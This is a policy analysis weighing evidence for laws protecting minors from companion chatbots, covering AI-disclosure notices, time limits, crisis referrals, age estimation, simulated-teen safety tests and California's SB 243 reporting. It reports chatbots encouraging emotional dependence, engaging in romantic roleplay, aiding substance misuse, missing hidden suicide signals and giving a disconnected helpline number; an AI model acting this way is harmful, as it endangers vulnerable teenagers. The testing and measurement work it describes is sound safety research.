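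*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence on minors. The researchers recruited 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each child read two chatbot conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it said that AI does not experience feelings and gave similar advice in a more neutral tone.

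The children trusted the warm chatbot more than the transparent one and rated their emotional closeness to it higher, at 3.62 out of 5 against 2.83. Among those who gave a usable answer, 67% preferred the warm chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. Legislators worry about vulnerable children using warm chatbots, and the children who preferred the warm one had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one.

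This is good evidence that design affects closeness, but it does not isolate the effect of the notice. The transparent chatbot also avoided speaking in the first person and dropped promises such as "I've got your back". Those changes may account for most of the effect on closeness. If so, the study supports New York's ban on claimed emotions more than Washington's hourly notice. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, similarly recommends warm replies that are honest about the system not being human, but this design advice still needs testing.

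Kim and colleagues also conclude that children found the two styles similarly helpful, but their evidence leaves some doubt. The warm chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88. This gap was wider than the one for trust, but only the trust gap was statistically significant in their models. The children were also reading someone else's conversation, and an upset child who gets a neutral reply to her own message might react differently.

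No published trial appears to have tested timed reminders on a companion chatbot, with minors or adults. Timing could matter a great deal. A teenager who chats for twenty minutes at a time will see Washington's notice at the start of every conversation, but she may never see Oregon's, which appears after three hours of continuing interaction. Laestadius wants researchers to study when operators should send or pause reminders. The state laws schedule them by elapsed time, so one could arrive while a teenager is describing how lonely she is.

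### Breaks and time limits

A break reminder interrupts a long session so that the teenager can decide whether to stop, while a time limit ends the session whether or not she wants to stop. Both are based on the assumption that she would be better off spending less time with the chatbot.

The evidence for that assumption is mixed and mostly concerns adults. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that chatbot conversations may leave people feeling lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to personal or impersonal conversations. The trial found no significant effect of chatbot type or conversation type on loneliness or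 emotional dependence. It compared ways of using a chatbot, so it doesn't show what reducing hours of use would achieve.

Research on break reminders comes from other products. *Can't Stop* (2026) compared the screen-time reminders that short-video apps already show with methods that make scrolling gradually harder, and measured how long people took to stop. It cautions that participants were used to the reminders but not to the gradual methods. A trial of chatbot notices would have the opposite problem, because a notice that teenagers have never seen might work for a week and then become less effective, as the third brake light did over several years.

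China has run the largest experiment with mandatory limits. From November 2019, online game companies had to limit under-18s to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined the playtime records of about 2.4 billion gamer profiles from the 11 weeks before the limits took effect and the 11 weeks after. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week.

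Heavy play rose from 0.77% to 0.88% of profiles in an average week. The researchers do not think the rule backfired, because the rise was well below the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful change, and countries without such a rule, such as Belgium and Sweden, saw larger increases over the same weeks. They also followed 10,000 individual players and found no reduction. Heavy play also did not fall after September 2021, when China cut minors' gaming to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

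This study is weak evidence against time limits, because the rule could have worked perfectly on minors without the study detecting it. The records do not include players' ages, and most players were probably adults. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in Zendle's data and the rule had stopped every one of them, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%, a change smaller than the rise that actually occurred.

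The 6.4% figure was measured after the rule took effect, so minors' share may have been higher before. Even so, the study gives much better evidence that the rule did not reduce heavy gaming overall than that it did not reduce heavy gaming by children. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge this limit but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective.

### When the operator ends the session

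California requires the operator to enforce its limits, just as China required game companies to identify each player, record the player's age and cut off minors. Operator enforcement is therefore not a reason to expect California's limits to work better than China's. Their effect depends on whether companies comply and whether children can go elsewhere.

Zendle and colleagues suggest that Chinese children may have escaped the limits by borrowing an adult's account, a known loophole, or by moving from large companies that obeyed the rule to small ones that did not. The data came mainly from games by small developers, so they may have captured the places where enforcement was weakest. Tencent says it complied, and the study does not show what happened to minors on Tencent's games.

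Unlike a parent or an on-screen notice, an operator that enforces a time limit can end a session after an hour on every device the child owns, because the conversation runs on its servers. The limit does not apply to other services, and a 14-year-old may get around it by logging in as her father.

Chatbots may differ from games here, but the direction of the difference is a guess. A player can fairly easily replace one racing game with another, but a teenager who has spent months talking to one character cannot take it to a rival service. She might therefore stop for the night, but she also has a stronger reason to find an adult's password. Studies of gaming don't help assess the risk of a badly timed cut-off, which is greater with chatbots because a child may be in the middle of telling one that she wants to die.

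### Crisis referrals

A crisis referral works only if the software recognises the crisis, the teenager contacts the service, and the service helps her. The state laws mostly regulate what the operator shows her. Researchers have run randomised trials on whether people who are shown a referral contact the service.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a trial on Koko, an app where users post about stressful situations and support one another. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. The app showed each of them a list of crisis services for their country and the problem they reported. Half then carried on using the app as usual. The app asked the other half how likely they were to use the services, and only 22% said "very likely".

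The rest of that group saw a menu of common reasons for not getting in touch and could tap any of them for a short reply. Just over half chose "I just want to chat", and 43% said they did not want anyone to call the police. Users who tapped that second option read that police interventions happen in fewer than 1% of cases.

About half a day later, 48.9% of the group that received the extra questions and replies said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the group that saw only the list. Both groups received the referral, so both versions of the app would satisfy a law that requires only a referral, even though the extra questions and replies increased reported use.

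The trial has serious limits. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and nobody checked their answers. If none of the people who did not reply had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. One of the three researchers co-founded Koko. The app did not record ages, although its users averaged 18 in a separate survey. Every participant saw the list, so the trial cannot show the effect of the list alone, or whether wording matters more than having a referral at all.

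A Dutch trial inspired by this one had less encouraging results. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited people who had scored as severe on an online test for suicidal thoughts and said they were not very likely to call a helpline. Nearly half of those who finished the trial were aged 16 to 24.

| | Jaroszewski and colleagues | Van der Burgt and colleagues |
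|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,580 | 1,222 |
| People who gave a final answer | 652 | 772 |
| Both groups received | A list of crisis services | A question about their reasons for not calling, advice, and a link to the helpline |
| One group also received | A question about their intentions, and replies to common worries | Advice tailored to their own reason |
| Outcome | Said they had used a crisis service | Clicked the link to the helpline |
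| Result with the extra help | 48.9% | 33.1% |
| Result without it | 39.8% | 35.7% |

Tailored advice did not increase clicks in the Dutch trial, but it did make people say they were more likely to call later. The results may differ because Jaroszewski and colleagues relied on what people said, while the Dutch researchers recorded what people did. Another possible explanation is that the Dutch researchers asked both groups why they did not want to call, and that question may help even without tailored advice.

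Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, about a third of each group clicked the helpline link when the last screen gave them a choice between "exit" and "helpline". The comparison is rough because the trial did not test the effect of this screen and its participants were volunteers. But it suggests that an immediate, one-tap connection may help more than carefully written advice. Adam's Law requires something similar in some emergencies.

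Even people who contact a helpline may not get further care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes a study of 376 callers to the US lifeline. Of the suicidal or distressed callers whom the lifeline referred for mental health care, 44% went on to use it.

### Recognising the crisis

None of this helps a teenager whose message the software misses. In tests on more than 10,000 posts, Koko's software caught 64% of the posts that human reviewers had classed as a crisis, though moderators also checked posts the software couldn't clearly classify.

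Suppose 1,000 teenagers write messages that signal a crisis, and those the software misses never contact anyone. The table applies the Koko trial's results to those the software detects.

| Software catches | Referral | Teenagers who use a crisis service |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | Standard list | 255 |
| 64% | List with replies to worries | 313 |
| 90% | Standard list | 358 |

Better wording would bring in 58 more teenagers, and better detection would bring in 103 more. These numbers depend on generous self-reports, but detection would still make the larger difference if the self-reported figures were lower. Oregon's statute specifies the helpline's name and hyperlink, which are the easiest parts of the process to check, but its requirement to use evidence-based detection methods may matter more.

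Companion apps have done badly in tests of how they respond to crises. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which researchers sent five companion apps more than 1,000 crisis messages, some more explicit than others. More than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. Participants in a 2025 study, *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, found that Wysa and Replika eventually recognised a crisis, but took too long and needed the user to state the danger directly. Operators have since replaced their models, so these results may not reflect how often the apps fail teenagers now.

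A referral can also appear on time and achieve little. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam Raine to seek help.

### Age assurance

Age assurance protects minors only indirectly, by determining which users receive the other safeguards, so its errors limit what those safeguards can achieve. An operator can mistake a minor for an adult, which removes the minor's protections, or an adult for a minor, who then has to prove their age or accept the children's version.

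The best public figures are for software that estimates age from a photograph of a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these products on government photographs. Its Challenge 25 test is based on the practice of asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The test measures how reliably the software flags people close to 17 for a further check, according to Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*.

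Age estimation software is improving quickly. In NIST's first round of tests in 2024, products wrongly passed between 4.7% and 35.3% of these young people, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST*. By May 2026, the best rate was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, as Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported.

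That low rate depends on the wide margin between 17 and 25. An operator that wants to let 18-year-olds in has to trade one error for the other. As an example, take a companion app with 1,000 users aged exactly 17, 1,000 aged 21 and 1,000 aged 30. Suppose its software has an average error of 2.5 years, the lowest that any product had achieved for South Asian women in Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation *σ* is 2.5 × √(π/2), or about 3.13 years. The share of 17-year-olds who pass is:

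1 − Φ((*T* − 17) / *σ*)

Here *T* is the estimated age a user needs to pass, and Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point.

| Out of 1,000 users of each age | Pass mark of 18 | Pass mark of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds who pass as adults | 375 | 5 |
| 21-year-olds who fail | 169 | 899 |
| 30-year-olds who fail | 0 | 55 |

With a pass mark of 18, more than a third of the 17-year-olds get the adult chatbot. Raising it to 25 stops nearly all of them, but 954 of the 2,000 adults must then prove their age with identification or some other method. The bell curve probably understates how often large errors occur. At NIST's best measured rate of 1.7%, 17 of the 17-year-olds would get through instead of 5.

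Performance in real use may be worse than either figure. NIST (2026) tests the software on visa and immigration photographs, border-crossing images and police mugshots. A 15-year-old at home can choose the lighting, put on make-up or have an older brother face the camera. Error rates also differ between groups. Biometric Update reports that one of the best-performing products wrongly judged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men to be too young.

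Some operators estimate age from behaviour instead. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that ChatGPT would predict which accounts probably belong to minors and give them extra protections. Adults misclassified as minors can verify their age to remove the restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not appear to have published an error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults placed in the teenage version. Complaints reveal only this kind of mistake, because a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to report it.

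### Ranking the safeguards

This ranking orders safeguards by how directly researchers have tested whether they protect people like the minors these laws cover. It excludes age assurance, which protects minors only through the other safeguards. The accuracy of age assurance has been measured better than that of any other technique here, and an operator that sets a high pass mark can keep most minors who do not cheat from passing as adults.

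| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crisis referral | Two randomised trials with people in crisis or with severe suicidal thoughts, many of them young | The trials disagree about what raises contact, and neither used a companion chatbot |
| 2 | Honesty about being an AI | Experiments in which labels or style changed closeness, one of them with 284 children | Closeness is not harm, and the children only read transcripts |
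| 3 | Time limit | Records from 2.4 billion gamer profiles, with no fall in heavy play | The records cannot pick out minors |
| 4 | Break reminder | Studies of other apps | No apparent trial on chatbots |
| 5 | Repeated "not human" reminder | Inference from studies of attachment | No apparent trial, and a plausible way to cause distress |

Break reminders and repeated "not human" notices rank lowest and close together because no direct evidence supports either. The "not human" notice ranks last because researchers have a specific reason to think it could hurt isolated teenagers, while a suggestion to take a break seems less likely to. Time limits rank above both only because researchers have studied a mandatory limit on a large scale, and their results give legislators little reason for confidence.

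## Whether harm to minors can be measured well enough to regulate

Legislators could judge a companion chatbot by what it says in tests, by how minors use it, or by what happens to their health. Health matters most, but changes in it are the hardest to attribute to a product. Suppose a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that her friends don't really care about her. Anyone who reads the transcript can see that the chatbot said it. If she then spends four hours a night on the app, the chatbot may have drawn her in, or she may already have been lonely. If she harms herself a month later, an investigator has to separate the chatbot's influence from that of her family, her school and any illness she already had.

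### What chatbots say under test

Researchers test chatbots by having another AI system play the teenager. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, ran 32,555 such conversations with 18 chatbots. Twelve clinicians helped to design the test:

1. A clinician writes a scenario, with the teenager's age and situation, an opening message, and facts to reveal later.
2. A language model plays the teenager for up to 20 exchanges and adapts its messages to the chatbot's replies.
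3. At certain points, the researchers copy the conversation and continue each copy differently. In one copy the teenager might agree to tell a parent, and in another she refuses.
4. A second language model, the AI judge, scores the transcript as pass, partial or fail on whichever of 22 safety criteria apply.

The researchers tested each chatbot with no added instructions and again with a "teen-aware" prompt. The prompt gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid romantic roleplay and discourage emotional dependence.

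| Criterion | Failed without the prompt | Failed with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Discourage emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| No romantic or sexual relationship | 26% | 5% |
| No help with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Notice indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt greatly reduced the behaviour it specifically discouraged, but it did not help chatbots detect when a teenager hinted at suicide without mentioning it. Without the prompt, chatbots were 11.8 percentage points more likely to diagnose a mental illness if the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, an effect that a test with only one message would have missed.

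These percentages overstate how often a chatbot fails in a single conversation. Mock and colleagues count a chatbot as failing a criterion if it fails in any version of a scenario, and the average scenario has about nine versions. A chatbot with an independent 10% chance of failing in each of nine versions would fail the criterion 1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 61%, of the time. A law that capped the failure rate would have to specify whether the cap applied to each version or to the scenario as a whole.

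Many failures are omissions. The criterion on recent self-harm requires chatbots to check for suicidal intent and injury, and they failed it in about 75% of the cases where it applied. A sympathetic reply that asked about neither would fail, though it would probably comply with New York's ban on promoting self-harm.

The researchers tested the underlying models through developer APIs, but teenagers use finished apps that add the operator's own instructions and filters. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports a test of 11 such apps, including those of Character.AI and Meta. One AI system again played the child and another graded the conversations, 47% of which failed. Most apps handled explicit subjects such as sexual abuse well, but they did worse with grooming and with children who were becoming too attached. Meta's app gave a simulated teenager with anorexia the number of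 a helpline that had been disconnected since 2023, a reply that would pass an inspection that checked only whether a number appeared.

Emotional dependence is the hardest of these harms to test for. KORA acknowledges that short conversations miss a bond that builds over weeks. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* notes that a chatbot can be unsafe because of how it manages a relationship, even if no single sentence is harmful. A test of 20 exchanges can show that a chatbot asks a child to keep secrets, but it can't show whether the child stops seeing her friends months later.

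Testers and operators can also disagree about whether a test was fair. Common Sense Media's testers sent more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, the testers received no parental alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

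OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, which means much of the testing may have finished too early, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A regulator could prevent such disputes by publishing the test conditions in advance, including how long each account must have been linked. If alerts do take hours to start working, a separate test should measure that delay, because a teenager could be in danger on the first evening.

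### How well the scorers agree

A limit on harmful replies can be enforced only if scorers usually agree on which replies are harmful. Mock and colleagues asked ten clinicians to score 30 conversations, assigning three to each conversation, and compared their scores with the AI judge's. For *CAREBench* (2026), another child-safety test, a second parent rescored 30 items that a panel of parents had scored. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) compares three AI judges on media recommendations for teenagers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how often clinicians agreed about replies to users in distress.

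| Study | Who scored | Agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues | AI judge and the majority of clinicians | 91% | 0.63 |
| Mock and colleagues | Three clinicians | Not reported | 0.55 |
| *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* | Three AI judges | 85.3% | 0.694 |
| *CAREBench* | Two parents | 78% | 0.525 |
| OpenAI | Clinicians | 71–77% | Not reported |

The last column matters because scorers who guess will sometimes agree. The studies use slightly different statistics, but the usual form is:

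*κ* = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The parents' 78% agreement and score of 0.525 imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 54% of the items.

Most of the scores behind the AI judge's 91% concerned whether a criterion applied at all, which makes the figure less impressive. On the 58 replies that both the judge and the clinicians' majority rated, the corrected figure was 0.66. The clinicians also disagreed with each other, for example about when a chatbot should ask about suicide and when asking might introduce a new worry. A better AI judge could not settle that disagreement. A legislature could reduce it by limiting the test to replies that nearly everyone would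 condemn, such as instructions for suicide, and addressing excessive praise through a different kind of rule.

Scoring errors matter more as harmful replies become rarer. If 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 conversations contain a harmful reply and the AI judge wrongly fails 1% of the rest, it will report about 1,000 false failures. People would have to check the reported failures before anyone could fairly penalise the operator.

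### How many clean tests are enough

A chatbot can pass every test and still give harmful replies to many minors. If it passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its operator can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but a rate just under that would still mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million risky conversations.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 depends on three assumptions that may not hold in practice:

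- **Each conversation is independent.** An operator could produce 3,000 conversations by varying 106 scenarios, the number that Mock and colleagues used. If every version of a scenario always had the same result, the operator would have only 106 independent tests, and could rule out only failure rates above about 2.8%.
- **The scorer misses nothing.** If the AI judge catches only 80% of harmful replies, 3,000 apparently clean tests support a limit of about 1 in 800.
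- **The test messages resemble what minors write.** OpenAI chooses its test conversations because they are likely to cause failures, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use.

Small samples are particularly weak evidence about individual risks. KORA tested each app with four conversations per risk. An app that passed all four could still have a true failure rate of up to 53% for that risk.

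Chatbots that perform similarly are also hard to rank. With the teen-aware prompt, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on its highest reasoning setting failed 33 of 438 applicable criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed 42 of 426. Even if every result were independent, two equally safe models would show a gap at least this large by chance more than one time in five, so a regulator could not fairly penalise OpenAI for ranking second.

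The prompt also changed how the models ranked. Without it, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%, while Muse Spark failed 28.9% of the time. The operator's instructions are part of the product, so a regulator should test the app as minors receive it.

Many chatbots now fail so often that regulators don't need very precise measurements. Even with the teen-aware prompt, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% of the applicable criteria. If a law capped failures at 5% and a chatbot failed 25 of 100 independent conversations, chance could not plausibly explain the result. Regulators could therefore enforce a generous limit on clear failures with a small test. They would need thousands of conversations and people to check the scores only after chatbots became much safer.

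### How minors use chatbots

An operator's records can show how long minors stay, how late they talk and how often they mention suicide. Outsiders mostly depend on surveys and on what companies choose to publish.

Survey results depend heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of US teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Common Sense Media's figure of 72% is the share of teenagers who had ever tried a companion chatbot. A regulator who used one survey as the baseline and the other to measure progress would mistake the difference between the questions for a large change in teenagers' behavior.

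In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same estimate for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the two groups may overlap. The estimates cover all users, with no separate rate for minors.

Even small detection errors can change such estimates considerably. In a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. If software catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will report about 2,200 users, or 0.22%. If it wrongly flags 0.5%, it will report about 6,200, or 0.62%, nearly triple the rate for the same users. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Comparing one company's rate with another's would be even less reliable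 unless both used the same software and definitions.

According to Geo News, OpenAI's first report on teenage use, published in October 2026, shows that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. California's three-hour reminder would therefore reach few teenage users.

Average usage figures can hide the teenagers who most concern legislators. If users averaged 15 minutes a day on a chatbot, the 2% who spent four hours a day would account for almost a third of the total time. Use of companion apps may also be much heavier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), a legislative analysis, puts the average for Character.AI users at around two hours a day. A useful reporting rule would require companies to report the share of minors whose daily use exceeds each of several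 fixed thresholds, such as one, two and four hours.

As evidence that its safeguards work, OpenAI reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. But if they would have stopped just as often without the reminder, it had no effect. OpenAI could test this by withholding the reminder from a random group of teenagers for a few weeks.

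### Trials of loneliness and dependence

Randomised trials deal with this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. In their four-week trial, Fang and colleagues asked adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign how much extra time people spent with it, so some may have talked to it more because they had become lonelier during the month.

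Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain the decline. The paper's March 2025 version also reported small differences in loneliness and dependence between types of chatbot and conversation, after adjusting for time spent, but the later version reported no significant ones. These results are a poor basis for a legal limit on loneliness or dependence.

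The trial also studied people unlike the minors that legislators want to protect. Participants were 40 years old on average, and most had never used a companion chatbot. They spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The results can't show what happens to a 14-year-old who talks to a virtual boyfriend for three hours every night.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a smaller trial that did include people who did not use a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The researchers found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. But a trial of this size can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could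 easily miss a smaller effect that would matter across millions of users.

Longer studies lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. Of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey, only 439 completed the second. The study would understate the harm if those who became most distressed stopped answering, or overstate it if contented users lost interest. The researchers adjusted statistically for who returned, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about the missing people that no one can fully check.

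No published trial appears to have randomly assigned adolescents to use or avoid a companion chatbot and then measured their loneliness or dependence. Ethics boards would have good reason to reject a study that gave a potentially harmful product to distressed 14-year-olds. They might accept one that asked teenagers who already use companion chatbots to stop for a month, with support for anyone who struggled. Until researchers run such trials, a legal limit on how lonely or dependent minors may become would rest mostly on studies of adults.

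### Why suicide rates can't grade a company

Suicide is too rare for a legislature to compare operators by how many of their young users die from it, even though it is the outcome behind the Setzer and Raine lawsuits. Counting suicides would avoid the need for questionnaires, and a death is much easier to define than emotional dependence.

Suppose 7 in every 100,000 minors die by suicide each year, and a very good safeguard cuts that to 5.6, a fall of one fifth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of minors needed in each group is:

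*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the annual death rate were 7 per 100,000 minors in one group and 5.6 per 100,000 in the other, each group would need about 5 million minors. Researchers would have to follow all 10 million for a year and compare roughly 350 deaths with 280.

A one-fifth reduction in deaths is also optimistic, since most young people who die by suicide may never have discussed it with a chatbot. If the safeguard reduced deaths by only one tenth, each group would need about 21 million minors, roughly the number of Americans aged 13 to 17.

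A single company's figures would mostly reflect chance. An app with 100,000 young users would average seven deaths a year among them, but chance would often produce as few as three or as many as twelve. An operator could halve the risk and still see its count rise. Most operators also would not know which users had died.

More common outcomes are easier to study. If 20% of minors reported serious suicidal thoughts over a year and a safeguard reduced that to 16%, also a fall of one fifth, researchers would need only about 1,450 minors in each group. They would have to rely on teenagers' own reports, but a trial of that size is feasible. Legislators could use it to judge whether a safeguard was worth requiring, but it would be too slow and expensive for checking every operator each year.

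### Prior distress

Confounding is another problem, and larger samples would not solve it. Distressed teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, so its users could have worse health than other teenagers even if the chatbot did them no harm. In the invented example below, 10,000 of 100,000 teenagers are already distressed. Each year, 20% of the distressed teenagers and 2% of the others harm themselves, whether or not they use chatbots heavily.

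| | Heavy chatbot users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed teenagers | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Other teenagers | 9,000 | 81,000 |
| Number who harm themselves | 980 | 2,820 |
| Share who harm themselves | 7.5% | 3.2% |

Heavy users of a chatbot could harm themselves more than twice as often as other users even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, because a larger share of them were already distressed teenagers. The same problem could make a harmful chatbot look safe if its users were unusually healthy to begin with.

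Researchers can compare teenagers who started with similar levels of distress, but only if they measured that distress accurately beforehand. Timing also complicates the comparison, because a chatbot might make a teenager more distressed in March, and that distress might then lead her to use it more in April.

A law that judged operators by their users' health could make matters worse. An operator that attracted lonely teenagers and helped them might have worse health figures than one that attracted happy teenagers and did nothing. The easiest way to improve the figures would be to close the accounts of users who seemed depressed.

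Random assignment solves the problem of prior distress because it puts similar numbers of distressed teenagers in each group. An operator could give a new safeguard to a random half of its young users, then survey both halves before giving it to the rest.

### California's count of crisis referrals

SB 243 uses a much simpler measure, the number of crisis referral notices an operator issued in the previous calendar year. From 1 July 2027, operators must report this number annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, along with their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users. The office will post data from the reports on its website. The first reports will cover referrals made in 2026.

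The count will be easy to misread. These four invented operators have the same number of users:

| Operator | Users in crisis | Share detected | Referrals to users not in crisis | Referrals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 40% | 50 | 450 |
| B | 1,000 | 90% | 50 | 950 |
| C | 2,000 | 45% | 50 | 950 |
| D | 1,000 | 40% | 550 | 950 |

Suppose operators B, C and D each report twice as many crisis referrals as operator A. B detects far more users in crisis than A does, but a reader could easily conclude that its chatbot is twice as dangerous. C has twice as many users in crisis as A, perhaps because its chatbot makes them worse or because it attracts people who are already unwell. D sends referrals to hundreds of people who mention death in a history essay. Regulators therefore can't use the count to rank the operators by safety. An operator could also lower its count by making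 its detector less sensitive, although that might violate the statute's requirement to use evidence-based methods.

The statute makes comparison even harder by providing that a report "shall include only the information listed". An operator apparently can't report how many users it has, how many of them are minors or how many conversations they held. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether 950 referrals came from 10,000 people or 10 million.

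An earlier version of the bill would have collected more revealing information. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in July 2025, that version would have required operators to undergo regular independent audits and to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself raised suicide. The first figure has the same weakness as the referral count. The second comes closer to measuring harmful replies, but an operator with poor detection would still report fewer incidents. It would also include cases where a chatbot asks a worried teenager whether she is thinking of suicide, which may be the right thing to do.

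Legislators would learn more from the share of crises that each operator detects. Operators can't easily measure this share from real conversations because missed crises are rare. If 1,500 users in a million are in crisis and the software misses 300, a reviewer who checked 10,000 unflagged users would expect to find only three. A better method would be to test every operator's software on the same simulated messages, some imitating teenagers in crisis and some imitating teenagers writing essays, and report both the crises missed and the unnecessary referrals. The simulated messages might not match how teenagers write, but the results would be comparable across operators.

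The referral count could still help the state office notice a sudden change at one operator. If an app reported 950 referrals one year and 90 the next, the office would have good reason to ask whether the app's detector had stopped working.

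## Whether mandates freeze technology or force it forward

Chatbots change faster than most regulated products, so a safeguard that works well in 2027 may be a poor choice by 2030. Montgomery and colleagues warn that technique rules "may lock in outdated countermeasures to evolving problems", while outcome rules leave companies free to invent something better. Researchers have tested similar claims in older industries, mostly by counting patents and checking what the new inventions achieved.

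### Sulphur dioxide and the scrubber

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations irritates the lungs and contributes to acid rain. A scrubber removes it by exposing the exhaust gas to a material, usually limestone, that reacts with the sulphur dioxide.

The first federal standards for new US coal plants, in 1971, limited sulphur dioxide emissions per unit of heat in the fuel. A plant could comply by burning low-sulphur coal, cleaning its coal or installing a scrubber. The 1979 standards instead required most new plants to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide, or 70% if their emissions were very low. This rule specified an outcome, but in practice only a scrubber could meet it, because commercial coal cleaning removed less than 30% of the sulphur. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) explains that the change was meant to protect miners' jobs in states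 with high-sulphur coal.

The 1990 law repealed the 90% requirement and capped total emissions. From 1995, the 263 dirtiest plants needed a tradable permit for each ton they emitted. Scrubbers accounted for 45% of that year's reductions, and the rest came from switching fuels, often to low-sulphur coal.

Both laws rewarded inventors for making scrubbers cheaper, but only the 1990 law rewarded them for making scrubbers that removed more than 90% of emissions. A plant that would emit 10,000 tons a year without a scrubber would emit 1,000 tons with a 90% scrubber and 500 with a 95% scrubber. The plant gained nothing from the better scrubber under the 1979 rule, but under the 1990 law it needed 500 fewer permits a year. Permit prices fell to roughly $100, at which the plant would save $50,000 a year.

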